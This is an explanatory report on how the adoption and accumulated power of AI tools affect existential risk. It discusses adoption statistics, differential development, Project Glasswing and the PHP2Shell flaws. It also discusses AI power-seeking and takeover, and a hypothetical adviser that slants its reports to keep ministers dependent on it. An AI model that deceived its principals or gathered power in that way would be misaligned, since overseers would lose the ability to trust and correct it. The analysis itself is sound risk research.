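# How the adoption and accumulated power of AI tools shape their effect on existential risk

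## What does it mean for a tool's effect on existential risk to depend on adoption and power?

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject into academic study with a 2002 article. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defined it as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and many later writers use that definition. Extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent worldwide dictatorship would also count.

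Artificial intelligence (AI) is among the most discussed sources of existential risk. Much of the discussion is about how capable AI systems will become, but their effect on the risk also depends on whether and how people use them. A system that could outthink every diplomat would not change the chance of war if nobody used it. If people did use it, its effect would depend greatly on who they were, what they asked of it and how much they let it do.

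### Tools, agents and misalignment

An AI tool is an AI system that people use for their own purposes, whether it only advises or also acts. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. A system can be both, such as an agent that books its owner's travel. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) reserves the term "agentic planning" for systems that use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A program that writes a business plan because a user asked for one does not count as an agent on that ground alone.

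An AI adviser to a government might read intelligence reports and diplomatic cables and recommend what ministers should do. While it only makes recommendations and people take the actions, it is a tool. It becomes an agent as well when officials let it send messages, move money or give orders without their approval at each step. This is delegation, which means letting an AI system make decisions or take actions that a person would otherwise handle or approve.

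The United Arab Emirates has something close to this. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*). In April 2026 he announced a target of moving half of government sectors and services to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). These are official statements of intent, and they don't show how much weight any minister gives the system's advice.

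Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. In Carlsmith's example, a system built to make money on the stock market that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent, but it was still pursuing the intended goal. A misaligned system competently pursues something its designers did not want, which Carlsmith compares to an employee stealing from the company. An AI adviser that slants its reports so that ministers keep relying on it is misaligned, while one that miscounts an enemy's missiles has made an ordinary error. The most feared result of misalignment is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity.

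### The adoption pattern

"Adoption pattern" means who uses AI, for what, in what order, how fast and how deeply. Each of these can vary while the AI adviser itself stays the same.

- Who: one government in a dispute may have the adviser, or both may.
- For what: officials may use it to forecast harvests or to recommend military moves.
- In what order: the generals may get a system that finds targets a year before the diplomats get one that drafts peace terms.
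- How fast: a two-year timetable like the Emirates' leaves ministries much less time to discover a system's faults than a twenty-year one would.
- How deeply: a minister may read the adviser's note alongside three others, or may sign whatever it recommends.

A tool's adoption and power can vary separately in practice, so the number of users captures only part of its effect on existential risk. Every clerk in one country might use AI to tidy up letters, while in another country only the war cabinet might use it, but follow its advice every time. The first country has far more users, but the second has handed over far more of the decisions that matter for existential risk.

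### Power, and who holds it

Most of this literature uses "power" to mean whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal. Carlsmith offers this as a rough definition, and Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, adopts it, giving money and general-purpose technologies as examples. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds information and improved cognition. Because power in this broad sense helps with almost any goal, a system might gather it even if its own goal has nothing to do with power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a system that manages a company's supply chain. Gathering resources and keeping options open may just be good ways to run a supply chain, and the system need not "want" power as a person might.

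Accumulated power is the authority, resources, influence and indispensability that an AI system, or whoever controls it, has gained over time. Indispensability is the easiest of these to overlook. For example, an AI adviser with no legal authority may have a lot of power if the officials who once did its work have retired and nobody has replaced them.

The words "or whoever controls it" cover two different situations. If the prime minister's office can quietly change the adviser's instructions, and the rest of the cabinet trusts the adviser, that trust gives the office power and the system is only the means. If nobody can any longer overrule the adviser or switch it off, the system itself holds the power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* and Bales both distinguish these cases. The difference matters because perfect alignment would remove the danger from the system but not from its controllers. Power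 concentration, in which a small group of people gains control over most important decisions, could result from AI that does exactly what its owners say.

Bales argues that whether people lose when AI gains power depends on the kind of power. "Power-to" is the capacity to do things, and several parties can gain it at once. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and patients become healthier. "Power-over" is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and when it is illegitimate, those under it lose by definition. The rough definition of power that Carlsmith and Bales share concerns power-to, so an AI system's growing power does not by itself imply that humans become weaker. That would take further steps, such as the system taking resources that people need or using its new abilities to control them. For example, an AI adviser that gains access to better satellite images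 can do more, and so can the ministers who read its reports, but if ministers no longer dare to refuse its recommendations, it has gained power over them.

### Direct cause and risk factor

AI could directly cause an existential catastrophe, and the standard example is AI takeover. Carlsmith's argument for taking this possibility seriously has six steps. First, it becomes feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, plan in pursuit of objectives, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Second, people have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. Third, it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look good enough to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems seek power in these ways, with very damaging results. Fifth, this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently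 lost power. Sixth, that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Adoption matters at two points in this argument, the incentive to deploy AI systems and the deployed systems that go wrong. It also affects whether an attempt to seize power would succeed. Bales reconstructs the worry as follows: AI systems might manage to seize power partly because they are capable and numerous, and partly because people will already have given them a great deal of power. Bales's own guess is that AI will not seek power insatiably and that people will act to reduce the danger. Carlsmith adds that a system that does not seek power can still do harm, but the power it already has limits that harm. This limit is more reassuring for a chatbot than for an AI adviser with authority over an air force.

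AI could also be an existential risk factor, meaning something that raises existential risk indirectly by making other dangers more likely or harder to handle. The concept comes from Ord, and the usual example is a war between great powers. Such a war might kill nobody outside the countries fighting it and still raise existential risk, because it would push governments towards nuclear and biological weapons.

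In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) proposed that AI that already existed or was close to deployment could raise existential risk, even without human-level AI. Rivalry between states over AI could turn into an arms race, which would tempt developers to skimp on safety, draw money and attention away from other dangers, and make a nuclear first strike or a biological weapons programme more likely. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, could spread falsehoods and deepen political division. Legislatures would then find it harder to act on any large threat, and the public would be less willing to follow advice in a pandemic. AI surveillance could help keep a repressive regime in power indefinitely, which would itself be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.

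Several of these routes pass through what Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call "compromised political decision-making". Their examples are social media and corporate lobbying, but a tool that gave a government bad advice would also fit. They thought relations between states deserved the most attention, because tension between states affected five of the six sources of existential risk they considered, while surveillance affected only one. They rightly called such comparisons speculative, since the number of routes doesn't show how much risk each one carries.

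The possibility that AI could help someone engineer a pathogen looks less speculative than it did in 2022, when Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen were tentative about it. By 2025, several companies were adding safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The larger gap in the 2022 paper is deliberate. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that AI could do a great deal to reduce existential risk, but they did not try to work out the balance. Their paper therefore gives good reason to think that the routes to existential risk exist, but does not establish whether AI raises the total risk.

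The same difficulty affects a related argument, that AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and make them available to more people. In the version given in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, mass destruction has until now needed the work of many people, most of whom would refuse, and AI could let a few people carry it out without them. AI Impacts also records the reply that AI should speed up protective work too.

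Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, developed the indirect picture further by contrasting a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment differs somewhat from both types because humanity loses influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces human participation, even without a collapse.

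### One adviser, three outcomes

Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours are in dispute. One sees the other's troops gathering near the border, and its cabinet consults the AI adviser.

In one version of the story, the adviser points out that the movements match an exercise held every autumn. Officials check this against their own sources, and the cabinet holds off. No war starts, so the tool has lowered existential risk.

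In another version, the same adviser works from intelligence that a nervous ministry has filtered, and a general asks it only for ways to show resolve. It recommends a partial mobilisation. Nobody asks how the other side will interpret this, and the other side mobilises in turn. The adviser has acted as a risk factor without any misalignment.

The last version takes ten years. The adviser is usually right, so ministers stop asking for second opinions, and the staff who used to write them move into other jobs. Because the neighbour's systems now respond within minutes, the cabinet authorises the adviser to order certain military moves itself. The adviser is now the real decision-maker, though its title has not changed. If it is well aligned, whoever sets its instructions has extraordinary power. If it is misaligned, it could cause a catastrophe directly, without first having to seize power.

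*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation that offers some evidence on the danger of letting a model decide. Language models played states through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 set options that ranged from negotiation to starting a conflict. Every model escalated at first, in every scenario, and the experimenters found no predictable pattern in the timing. Those models are now well behind the best available, so the result is a poor guide to how a current system would behave. The models' choices also took effect directly, and the same model might produce a different result if a cabinet read and debated its suggestions.

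This report examines the claim that a tool's effect on existential risk depends not only on its capability but also on its adoption pattern and on the power that it or its controllers have accumulated. Let ΔR be the change in existential risk that a tool causes, compared with a world without it. Under this claim, for at least some levels of capability, ΔR is positive under one combination of adoption and power and negative under another.

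Capability still matters a lot. A system too weak to be useful will have almost no effect on existential risk, however people adopt it. The harder case is a misaligned system that might be capable enough to seize power from inside its developer's data centre before the public had adopted it at all. Someone who expects systems like that soon will reasonably think that capability and alignment largely determine the risk. Bales thinks the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require AI to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this remains speculative.

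## How widely and how unevenly has AI been adopted?

Most statistics on AI adoption come from American businesses and workers. By autumn 2026, about a quarter of US firms said they used AI, and about two-fifths of US workers said they used it in their jobs. These figures are a fairly good measure of how fast adoption is spreading, but a weaker measure of how deeply firms and workers use AI. They barely cover ministries, armed forces or biological laboratories, where a change in AI use could matter more for existential risk than a change across thousands of shops.

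### Firms in the Census Bureau's survey

The most regular count of AI adoption is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). A business counts as a user if it reports using AI in any function during the previous two weeks. By that definition, the share of businesses with employees that used AI rose from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running copy of the results kept by the consultancy Kent Applied.

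Large firms use AI at much higher rates than small ones. Averaging the six surveys up to the same October date, Willison found a rate of 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees and 33.5% among those with 100 to 249. Size makes little difference among small firms, where those with one to four employees, at 23.3%, were slightly ahead of those with five to nineteen. Adoption also varies widely by industry. In early May 2026, when the national rate was just under 20%, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the information sector at 39.7%, finance and insurance at 33.9% and retail at around 14%.

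These figures cannot be compared directly with older ones, because the Bureau changed its question on 17 November 2025. It used to ask whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and now asks about use in "any of its business functions". A furniture factory whose accounts department used a chatbot could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Under the old wording, the national rate rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group. Most of the jump to 17.3% in November must come from the new question, because the rate had been rising much more slowly until then.

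In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data in which AI use by large companies seemed to be falling, to about 12%. The Bureau no longer asks the question behind that chart, so later data can't be used to check whether the decline was real. If it was, it didn't last. Under the new question, the rate for large companies rose from around 30% in February 2026 to over 40% in October.

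In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with an executive order. The first two results after the change were 24.2% and 25.0%, so there is no obvious sign that the new name confused the businesses surveyed.

### Why one season produced 18%, 41% and 78%

In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025. One of them covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code and the like.

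| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's business survey | Businesses | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Share of firms | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Generative AI used for their job | Share of workers | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | AI adopted by the firm | Share of workers whose firm has adopted AI | 78% |

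These measures can differ widely. Suppose an economy has ten firms. Nine employ 10 people each and do not use AI. The tenth employs 910 people, 400 of whom use it. The adoption rate is 10% for firms and 40% for workers (400 out of 1,000). Weighting firms by employment gives 91%, because everyone at the large firm counts, including the 510 people who don't use AI.

Let firm i have nᵢ workers, of whom uᵢ use AI, and let aᵢ be 1 if the firm uses AI and 0 otherwise. With N firms, the three rates are Σaᵢ/N, Σuᵢ/Σnᵢ and Σnᵢaᵢ/Σnᵢ. American jobs are concentrated in large firms, as in the example. By Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of all firms but provide 56.2% of the jobs.

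Weighting by employment explains less than a quarter of the 60-point gap between the Census Bureau's figure and the Atlanta Fed's. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the Bureau's own survey this way, and the adoption rate rose from 18% to 32%. Allen suggests several other causes. The Bureau originally designed its question to pick up significant use, and businesses may still leave out casual use when they answer. About a tenth of them say they don't know. Executives may also feel pressure to report that their firms have adopted AI.

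The 32% figure is also suspiciously low next to the 41% of workers. If both surveys covered the same people and a firm counted as a user whenever any of its staff used AI, the share of workers who use AI could not exceed the share employed at AI-using firms. Some of the difference may come from workers the business survey doesn't cover, such as government employees. But many businesses probably also answer no while some of their staff are using AI, because the person filling in the form doesn't know about it or thinks it too trivial to mention.

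Surveys of big organisations report even higher adoption. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. The survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and 36% of them worked for organisations with revenue above a billion dollars, so it is weak evidence about the typical firm in any country.

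### Many users, few hours

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI, most commonly to generate text. Over two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours. About nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. The Atlanta Fed took part in this project, so its 78% and the 69% here are not independent estimates.

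Nordqvist reports in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (2026) that 45.2% of employed US adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but it took up only 6.3% of total work hours. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, that is roughly 14% of a user's work time, or five or six hours in a forty-hour week.

Use also varies widely among people who do the same work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their tasks they used AI for, and describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". According to a 2026 column of the same name from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but for fewer than 3% of tasks, at least half of the people who do the task use AI for it. Two people in the same profession may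 therefore differ more in their use of AI than two professions do on average.

The share of workers using generative AI fell to 40.5% in the third quarter of 2026, the first drop since late 2024, according to *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026). The Census Bureau's adoption rate for firms kept rising that summer. Brown has found no explanation for the drop, and one quarter is too little to call a trend, especially after such a large two-year rise.

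### Where the money goes

Payment records don't depend on what people choose to report. Ramp, which issues corporate cards and sells expense software, counts a business as an adopter if it pays for an AI product in a given month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of Ramp's business customers did so in October 2026.

Spending is far more uneven than adoption. Adoption rates count a firm with a single subscription the same as one that spends heavily. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee that month, while the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee, more than 600 times as much. OpenAI and Anthropic are the two most popular AI companies among Ramp's customers, and Kharazian attributes 80% of the revenue going to them to 1% of businesses. These are mostly venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams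 accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

Ramp's rate is more than double the Census Bureau's, most likely because of its sample. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI, but the index covers only businesses that use Ramp, and there is no reason to think they are typical. The post also notes that payment data leave out free tools and AI features inside other software. Paying for AI also doesn't prove that a company uses it, since its staff may ignore the subscription.

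Payment records are especially likely to miss the use of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A group that runs such a model on its own machines needn't pay an AI company. The limited evidence suggests that American use of these models is low but may be rising. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI used open models, and Ramp data with a similarly low figure for businesses. They also note large recent gains for open models on low-cost services popular with heavy users. The missing users hardly matter for most economic questions, but they matter more for existential risk because no company can cut off someone who already has a copy of a model.

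### Differences between countries

Across countries, income strongly predicts AI use. In 2025, Anthropic published figures on the use of its chatbot, Claude, by country. The United States accounted for 21.6% of use, followed by India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic also adjusted for population by dividing each country's share of use by its share of the world's working-age population. Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea ranked highest after this adjustment.

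On average, a country with 1% higher income per person used Claude 0.7% more per person. If this relationship held across large income gaps, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person (10 to the power 0.7). Anthropic suggests that good internet connections and economies built on office work explain part of the link, and warns that AI could widen the gap in living standards, as electrification did.

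These figures cover only one company's product, though, so a country where people mostly use rival systems, such as China, will look like a low adopter whatever its real use. The figures are also becoming dated. In a 2026 edition of the same research, Anthropic acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because a growing share of use consists of long tasks that Claude carries out as an agent.

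### Governments, armed forces, infrastructure and laboratories

None of these surveys or payment records gives an adoption rate for governments, armed forces, critical infrastructure or biological laboratories. The Census Bureau's survey covers nonfarm businesses with employees, as Dror Poleg notes, so it omits governments and armed forces. The United Arab Emirates has only set a target for using AI agents in government.

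In Anthropic's data, people in the District of Columbia used Claude at almost four times the rate expected for its working-age population, a higher ratio than in any US state. The city's most distinctive uses included editing documents and searching for information. Some of these users presumably work for the federal government, but the data don't identify their employers or show whether Claude's output changed anyone's decisions.

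Adoption figures by industry are a rough substitute for data on critical infrastructure. Governments often count finance and health care as critical, and both are above the national average. About a third of finance and insurance businesses used AI in May 2026, and Kent Applied's copy of the Census results gives 27.6% for health care and social assistance in early October. But a power company that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter would count the same as one that lets AI balance the grid, even though only the second has given AI any influence over the power supply.

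Official statistics don't report biological laboratories' use of AI separately. Allen explains that official classifications put pharmaceutical companies under manufacturing and life-science research firms under professional services. Their AI use is therefore averaged with that of car plants and law firms. Anthropic found that the share of Claude conversations about tasks in the physical and social sciences rose from 6% to 8% over about nine months to 2025, but that category is much too broad to show what biologists were doing, let alone those who work with dangerous pathogens.

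### Authority and purpose

A better count of users in these places still wouldn't show how much AI decides there, which is the most important thing to know. Calling a tool an "agent" doesn't show how much authority it has either. Brown cites a Wharton survey in which two-thirds of company departments used AI agents but only 17% let one finish a task without a person approving each step. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that business use in Ramp's data falls sharply at weekends, which suggests that people still supervise most of it.

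Adoption rates also don't show whether protective uses are growing faster than dangerous ones. The Census Bureau has begun asking about AI use in 15 business functions, including research and development, but a firm that uses AI to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences would give the same answer as one that uses it to make viruses easier to engineer. The count of adopters also includes vaccine makers that use AI but not terrorist groups that do.

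## Can the same AI tool both raise and lower existential risk?

An AI system that finds security flaws in software can help maintainers fix them or help criminals and hostile governments exploit them. The system is equally capable in both cases, so its effect depends largely on who uses it first. This order is the concern of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

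### Bostrom's argument about order

The term comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom thought that if a technology could make a lot of money and doesn't need rare materials or large factories, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned. A leaky ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for a self-replicating weapon, because a single escape could be catastrophic. People have more influence over how quickly technologies arrive, and sometimes over which arrives first. In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

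He considered an advance neutral for security if it helped attack and defence equally, unless it came from "countries we identify as responsible". That exception matters for AI tools because many of them help both attack and defence, so whether they protect anyone depends on who has them.

Bostrom applied similar reasoning to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. He thought it dangerous but still wanted it early, partly because it could shorten the period in which nanotechnology weapons existed without defences against them. He thought developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. This argument assumes that humanity must eventually face the dangers of superintelligence and that waiting wouldn't leave it much better prepared. Someone who thinks ten more years of safety research would help a great deal has good reason to reject the argument.

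### Three groups of helpful tools

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt applied the idea to AI tools in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Forethought is a research group that studies how society could handle rapid AI progress. They sort the most promising tools by whether each helps people understand a problem, coordinate a response or deal with one particular danger.

Tools for understanding include forecasting systems, fact-checkers and AI that helps with philosophy. A good forecasting system could warn a government about a new technology early enough to prepare. If two rival governments trusted its record, it could bring their expectations closer together, which might prevent a war that each side wrongly expected to win. Help with philosophy matters because humanity could make a catastrophic moral mistake without noticing it, and because superintelligent AI with poor philosophical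 foundations might go wrong.

Coordination tools address situations where everyone would prefer an agreement but nobody can reach one. Two AI developers might both want to slow down, but each fears that the other will secretly carry on. An AI negotiator could take confidential information from both and search for terms that suit them. An AI inspector could then check that each was keeping its promise without revealing either developer's trade secrets. AI could also watch for anyone building extremely destructive weapons while exposing less of people's private lives than ordinary surveillance does.

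Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that coordination tools could do serious harm. The tools could help a small group gain power and keep it. Tools that make promises binding could also make threats binding. If a state could build a system certain to carry out a threat, its rivals would have a reason to set up their own threats first. Humanity could even bind itself permanently to a bad choice before it was wise enough to choose well.

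Tools for particular dangers include automated research into AI safety, better information security and systems that detect new pathogens. Automated safety research would help most if it arrived before AI was doing most of the research that makes AI more capable, because safety methods might then keep up. Information security helps less directly. If thieves can't copy a powerful model, fewer groups will have one, and those groups may find it easier to agree not to race. Screening orders could stop someone from getting the material for a pandemic virus, while AI disease surveillance could detect an outbreak early enough to contain it.

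The paper discusses harms only for coordination tools, which seems to understate the risks of the others. A forecast of how a country would respond to an invasion is useful to the invader as well as to a mediator. Developers who automate safety research may also learn how to automate other AI research, a point made in the paper's appendices.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think people could realistically bring an important tool forward by a few weeks or months if it has obvious commercial value, and perhaps by years if it is neglected, but they don't expect anyone to manage decades. Some of their proposals are technical, such as collecting specialised training data or persuading companies to spend more computing power on protective uses. Others concern adoption. A better interface, a trusted brand or a government department ready to use a tool could matter as much as a better model.

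### AI and public reasoning

AI tools that can improve people's understanding can also worsen it. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) examines how AI could change the way people work out what is true. AI helps by making claims easier to check. A reader could trace a claim to its origin in seconds, see how often the person making it had been right, and get forecasts as good as those of the best human forecasters. AI could also spread knowledge beyond small expert communities, so that a cabinet facing an unfamiliar threat could quickly get a competent briefing.

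But AI could mislead people without anyone intending it. In subjects where answers are hard to check, it can produce plausible errors much faster than people can catch them. People also struggle to tell good reasoning tools from poor ones in these subjects, and may trust the wrong one. A company could use its own profits as a training signal for its AI system and bias the answers without deciding to deceive anyone. Some people would also use AI to mislead others on purpose. A government, for example, could produce propaganda tailored to each reader.

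Early adoption may reinforce either outcome. Suppose newspapers adopt a fact-checking system that is often wrong about medicine. Readers get used to it, so a more accurate rival finds few customers. Later models train on articles that repeat its errors, and then make the same errors. Readers who rely on a poor fact-checker are also worse at noticing that they need a better one. If the newspapers had started with an accurate system, the same effects would have helped keep standards high.

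Forethought acknowledges that large-scale deception has usually needed many willing helpers, and that people who notice it lose trust and find other ways to check what they hear. But Forethought expects AI to weaken both limits, because automated labour can replace the helpers and AI may change what people read faster than institutions can adapt. The evidence is mostly historical comparison. Good reasoning reinforced itself in the Scientific Revolution, as bad reasoning does in cults. These cases make self-reinforcement plausible but don't show how strong it will be with AI.

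The danger also varies between tools. Forethought suggests that software for tracing claims to their source inherently favours honest people, because a claim's history is hard to fake. Politicians might respond with subtler language, but readers would still be better off. A system that writes persuasive text does not favour honest people in this way.

### A worked example of order

The length of time between a new danger and the defence against it can greatly affect the total risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cheap way to make a pandemic virus carries a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe each month until people adopt a defence. If they adopt one after 12 months, the total risk is 1 − 0.998¹², or about 2.4%. If they adopt the same defence after 6 months, the risk is 1 − 0.998⁶, or about 1.2%, so the earlier date roughly halves it. In general, a monthly chance h and a gap of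 g months give a risk of 1 − (1 − h)^g.

That result depends on several assumptions, and changing one at a time makes a large difference.

| Assumption | Risk if the defence arrives on its original date | Risk if work on the defence brings it forward by six months |
|---|---|---|
| The monthly risk is constant and the defence removes all of it | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Most of the risk comes in the first month | 2.4% | 2.2% |
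| The defence removes only half of the monthly risk (total over two years) | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| The same work brings the danger forward by four months | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| The same work brings the danger forward by eight months | 2.4% | 2.8% |

In the second row, the risk is 2% in the first month and 0.04% in each later month. If attackers are ready to act as soon as they can, a defence that arrives six months later misses most of the danger, and one that arrives after twelve months misses only a little more. The defence would need to be in place before the danger begins. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt similarly say that a small speed-up could reverse the order in which a danger and its defence arrive.

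The last row is the clearest case of a helpful tool raising existential risk without any fault or misuse. The defence arrives six months sooner, but the work on it also brings the danger forward by eight months, so the world spends 14 months unprotected instead of 12.

The calculation also counts the months until people adopt the defence, which may be long after its invention. If a laboratory develops a way to screen DNA orders after six months but the companies that make DNA take another six to install it, the risk is still 2.4%. Nobody knows the true monthly risk from any such danger. If it were 0.02%, the speed-up in the first row would remove only 0.12 percentage points.

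### Early access for defenders: Project Glasswing

Events in software security tested these ideas in 2026. In early April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This programme, Project Glasswing, aimed to let the organisations behind important software fix it before attackers had a comparable model.

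Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

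Fixing the flaws was slower than finding them, especially in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical. By then, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects, and the maintainers had fixed 75, about one in seven.

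Some of the delay was normal, because Anthropic was still early in the 90 days it allows before publishing a flaw. It was also probably not counting some fixes that maintainers had made quietly. But several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Anthropic concluded that people's capacity to check, report and repair flaws had replaced discovery as the limit on progress.

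In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the defenders had a head start of roughly that length. Anthropic created this head start by speeding up protective use and holding back public access. These are the two halves of Bostrom's idea, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concentrate on the first.

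The repair figures are more useful than the number of flaws found for judging whether defenders act before attackers. An attacker can still exploit a flaw that a defender has found but not fixed, and somebody may steal or leak the report describing it. The number of flaws found also doesn't show how many attacks the programme prevented, because nobody knows which flaws attackers would have discovered.

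### The rush to patch PHP

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released urgent fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a website's server. Security researchers called the pair PHP2Shell.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team considered several repairs, all with drawbacks, and couldn't reach the consensus its rules required. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls a "structural failure". The Foundation also scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but the repair became its top priority only in August.

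On 11 August a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a reliable way to use the flaw to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Whittaker (2026) says in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that AI helped Calif turn bugs that had seemed impossible to exploit into working attacks. Since two friendly teams found the same problem at about the same time, a hostile team could plausibly have found it too.

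The developers worked for months to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the official identifiers of the flaws began circulating online, and the developers published the fixes the next day. Governments in Europe and elsewhere took websites offline (AsiaOne, *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble*, 2026). The British government ordered dozens of official sites offline (McElroy, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*, 2026).

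Some attackers tried to exploit PHP2Shell before the fixes were released. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and mass activity to shortly after the release. These attempts don't seem to have led to break-ins on the same scale. Whittaker, who had expected a wave of mass hacking, reported on 30 October that it had not come. But some individual cases were serious. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries.

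The repair was also incomplete. In November PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) says that one of the patches corrected an inadequate fix from October.

In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked whether the world had overreacted. We can't tell from the small number of known break-ins, because we would expect few whether the defence had succeeded or the threat had been exaggerated. Whittaker credits the early distribution of fixes but also luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit.

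As in the worked example, adoption of the fix mattered more than its existence, but in this episode different organizations adopted it at different times. A large host might have had the fix before the public knew about the flaws, while a small business might still be running the old version. Publishing a fix can also increase the risk to those who don't install it, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the weakness.

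Glasswing and the PHP emergency are evidence about whether defenders can use a head start, though neither came near an existential catastrophe. Software is also an easier case than most, because the owner of a vulnerable website can take it offline for a day to repair it, which is not an option for a population in a pandemic.

### Objections to speeding up helpful tools

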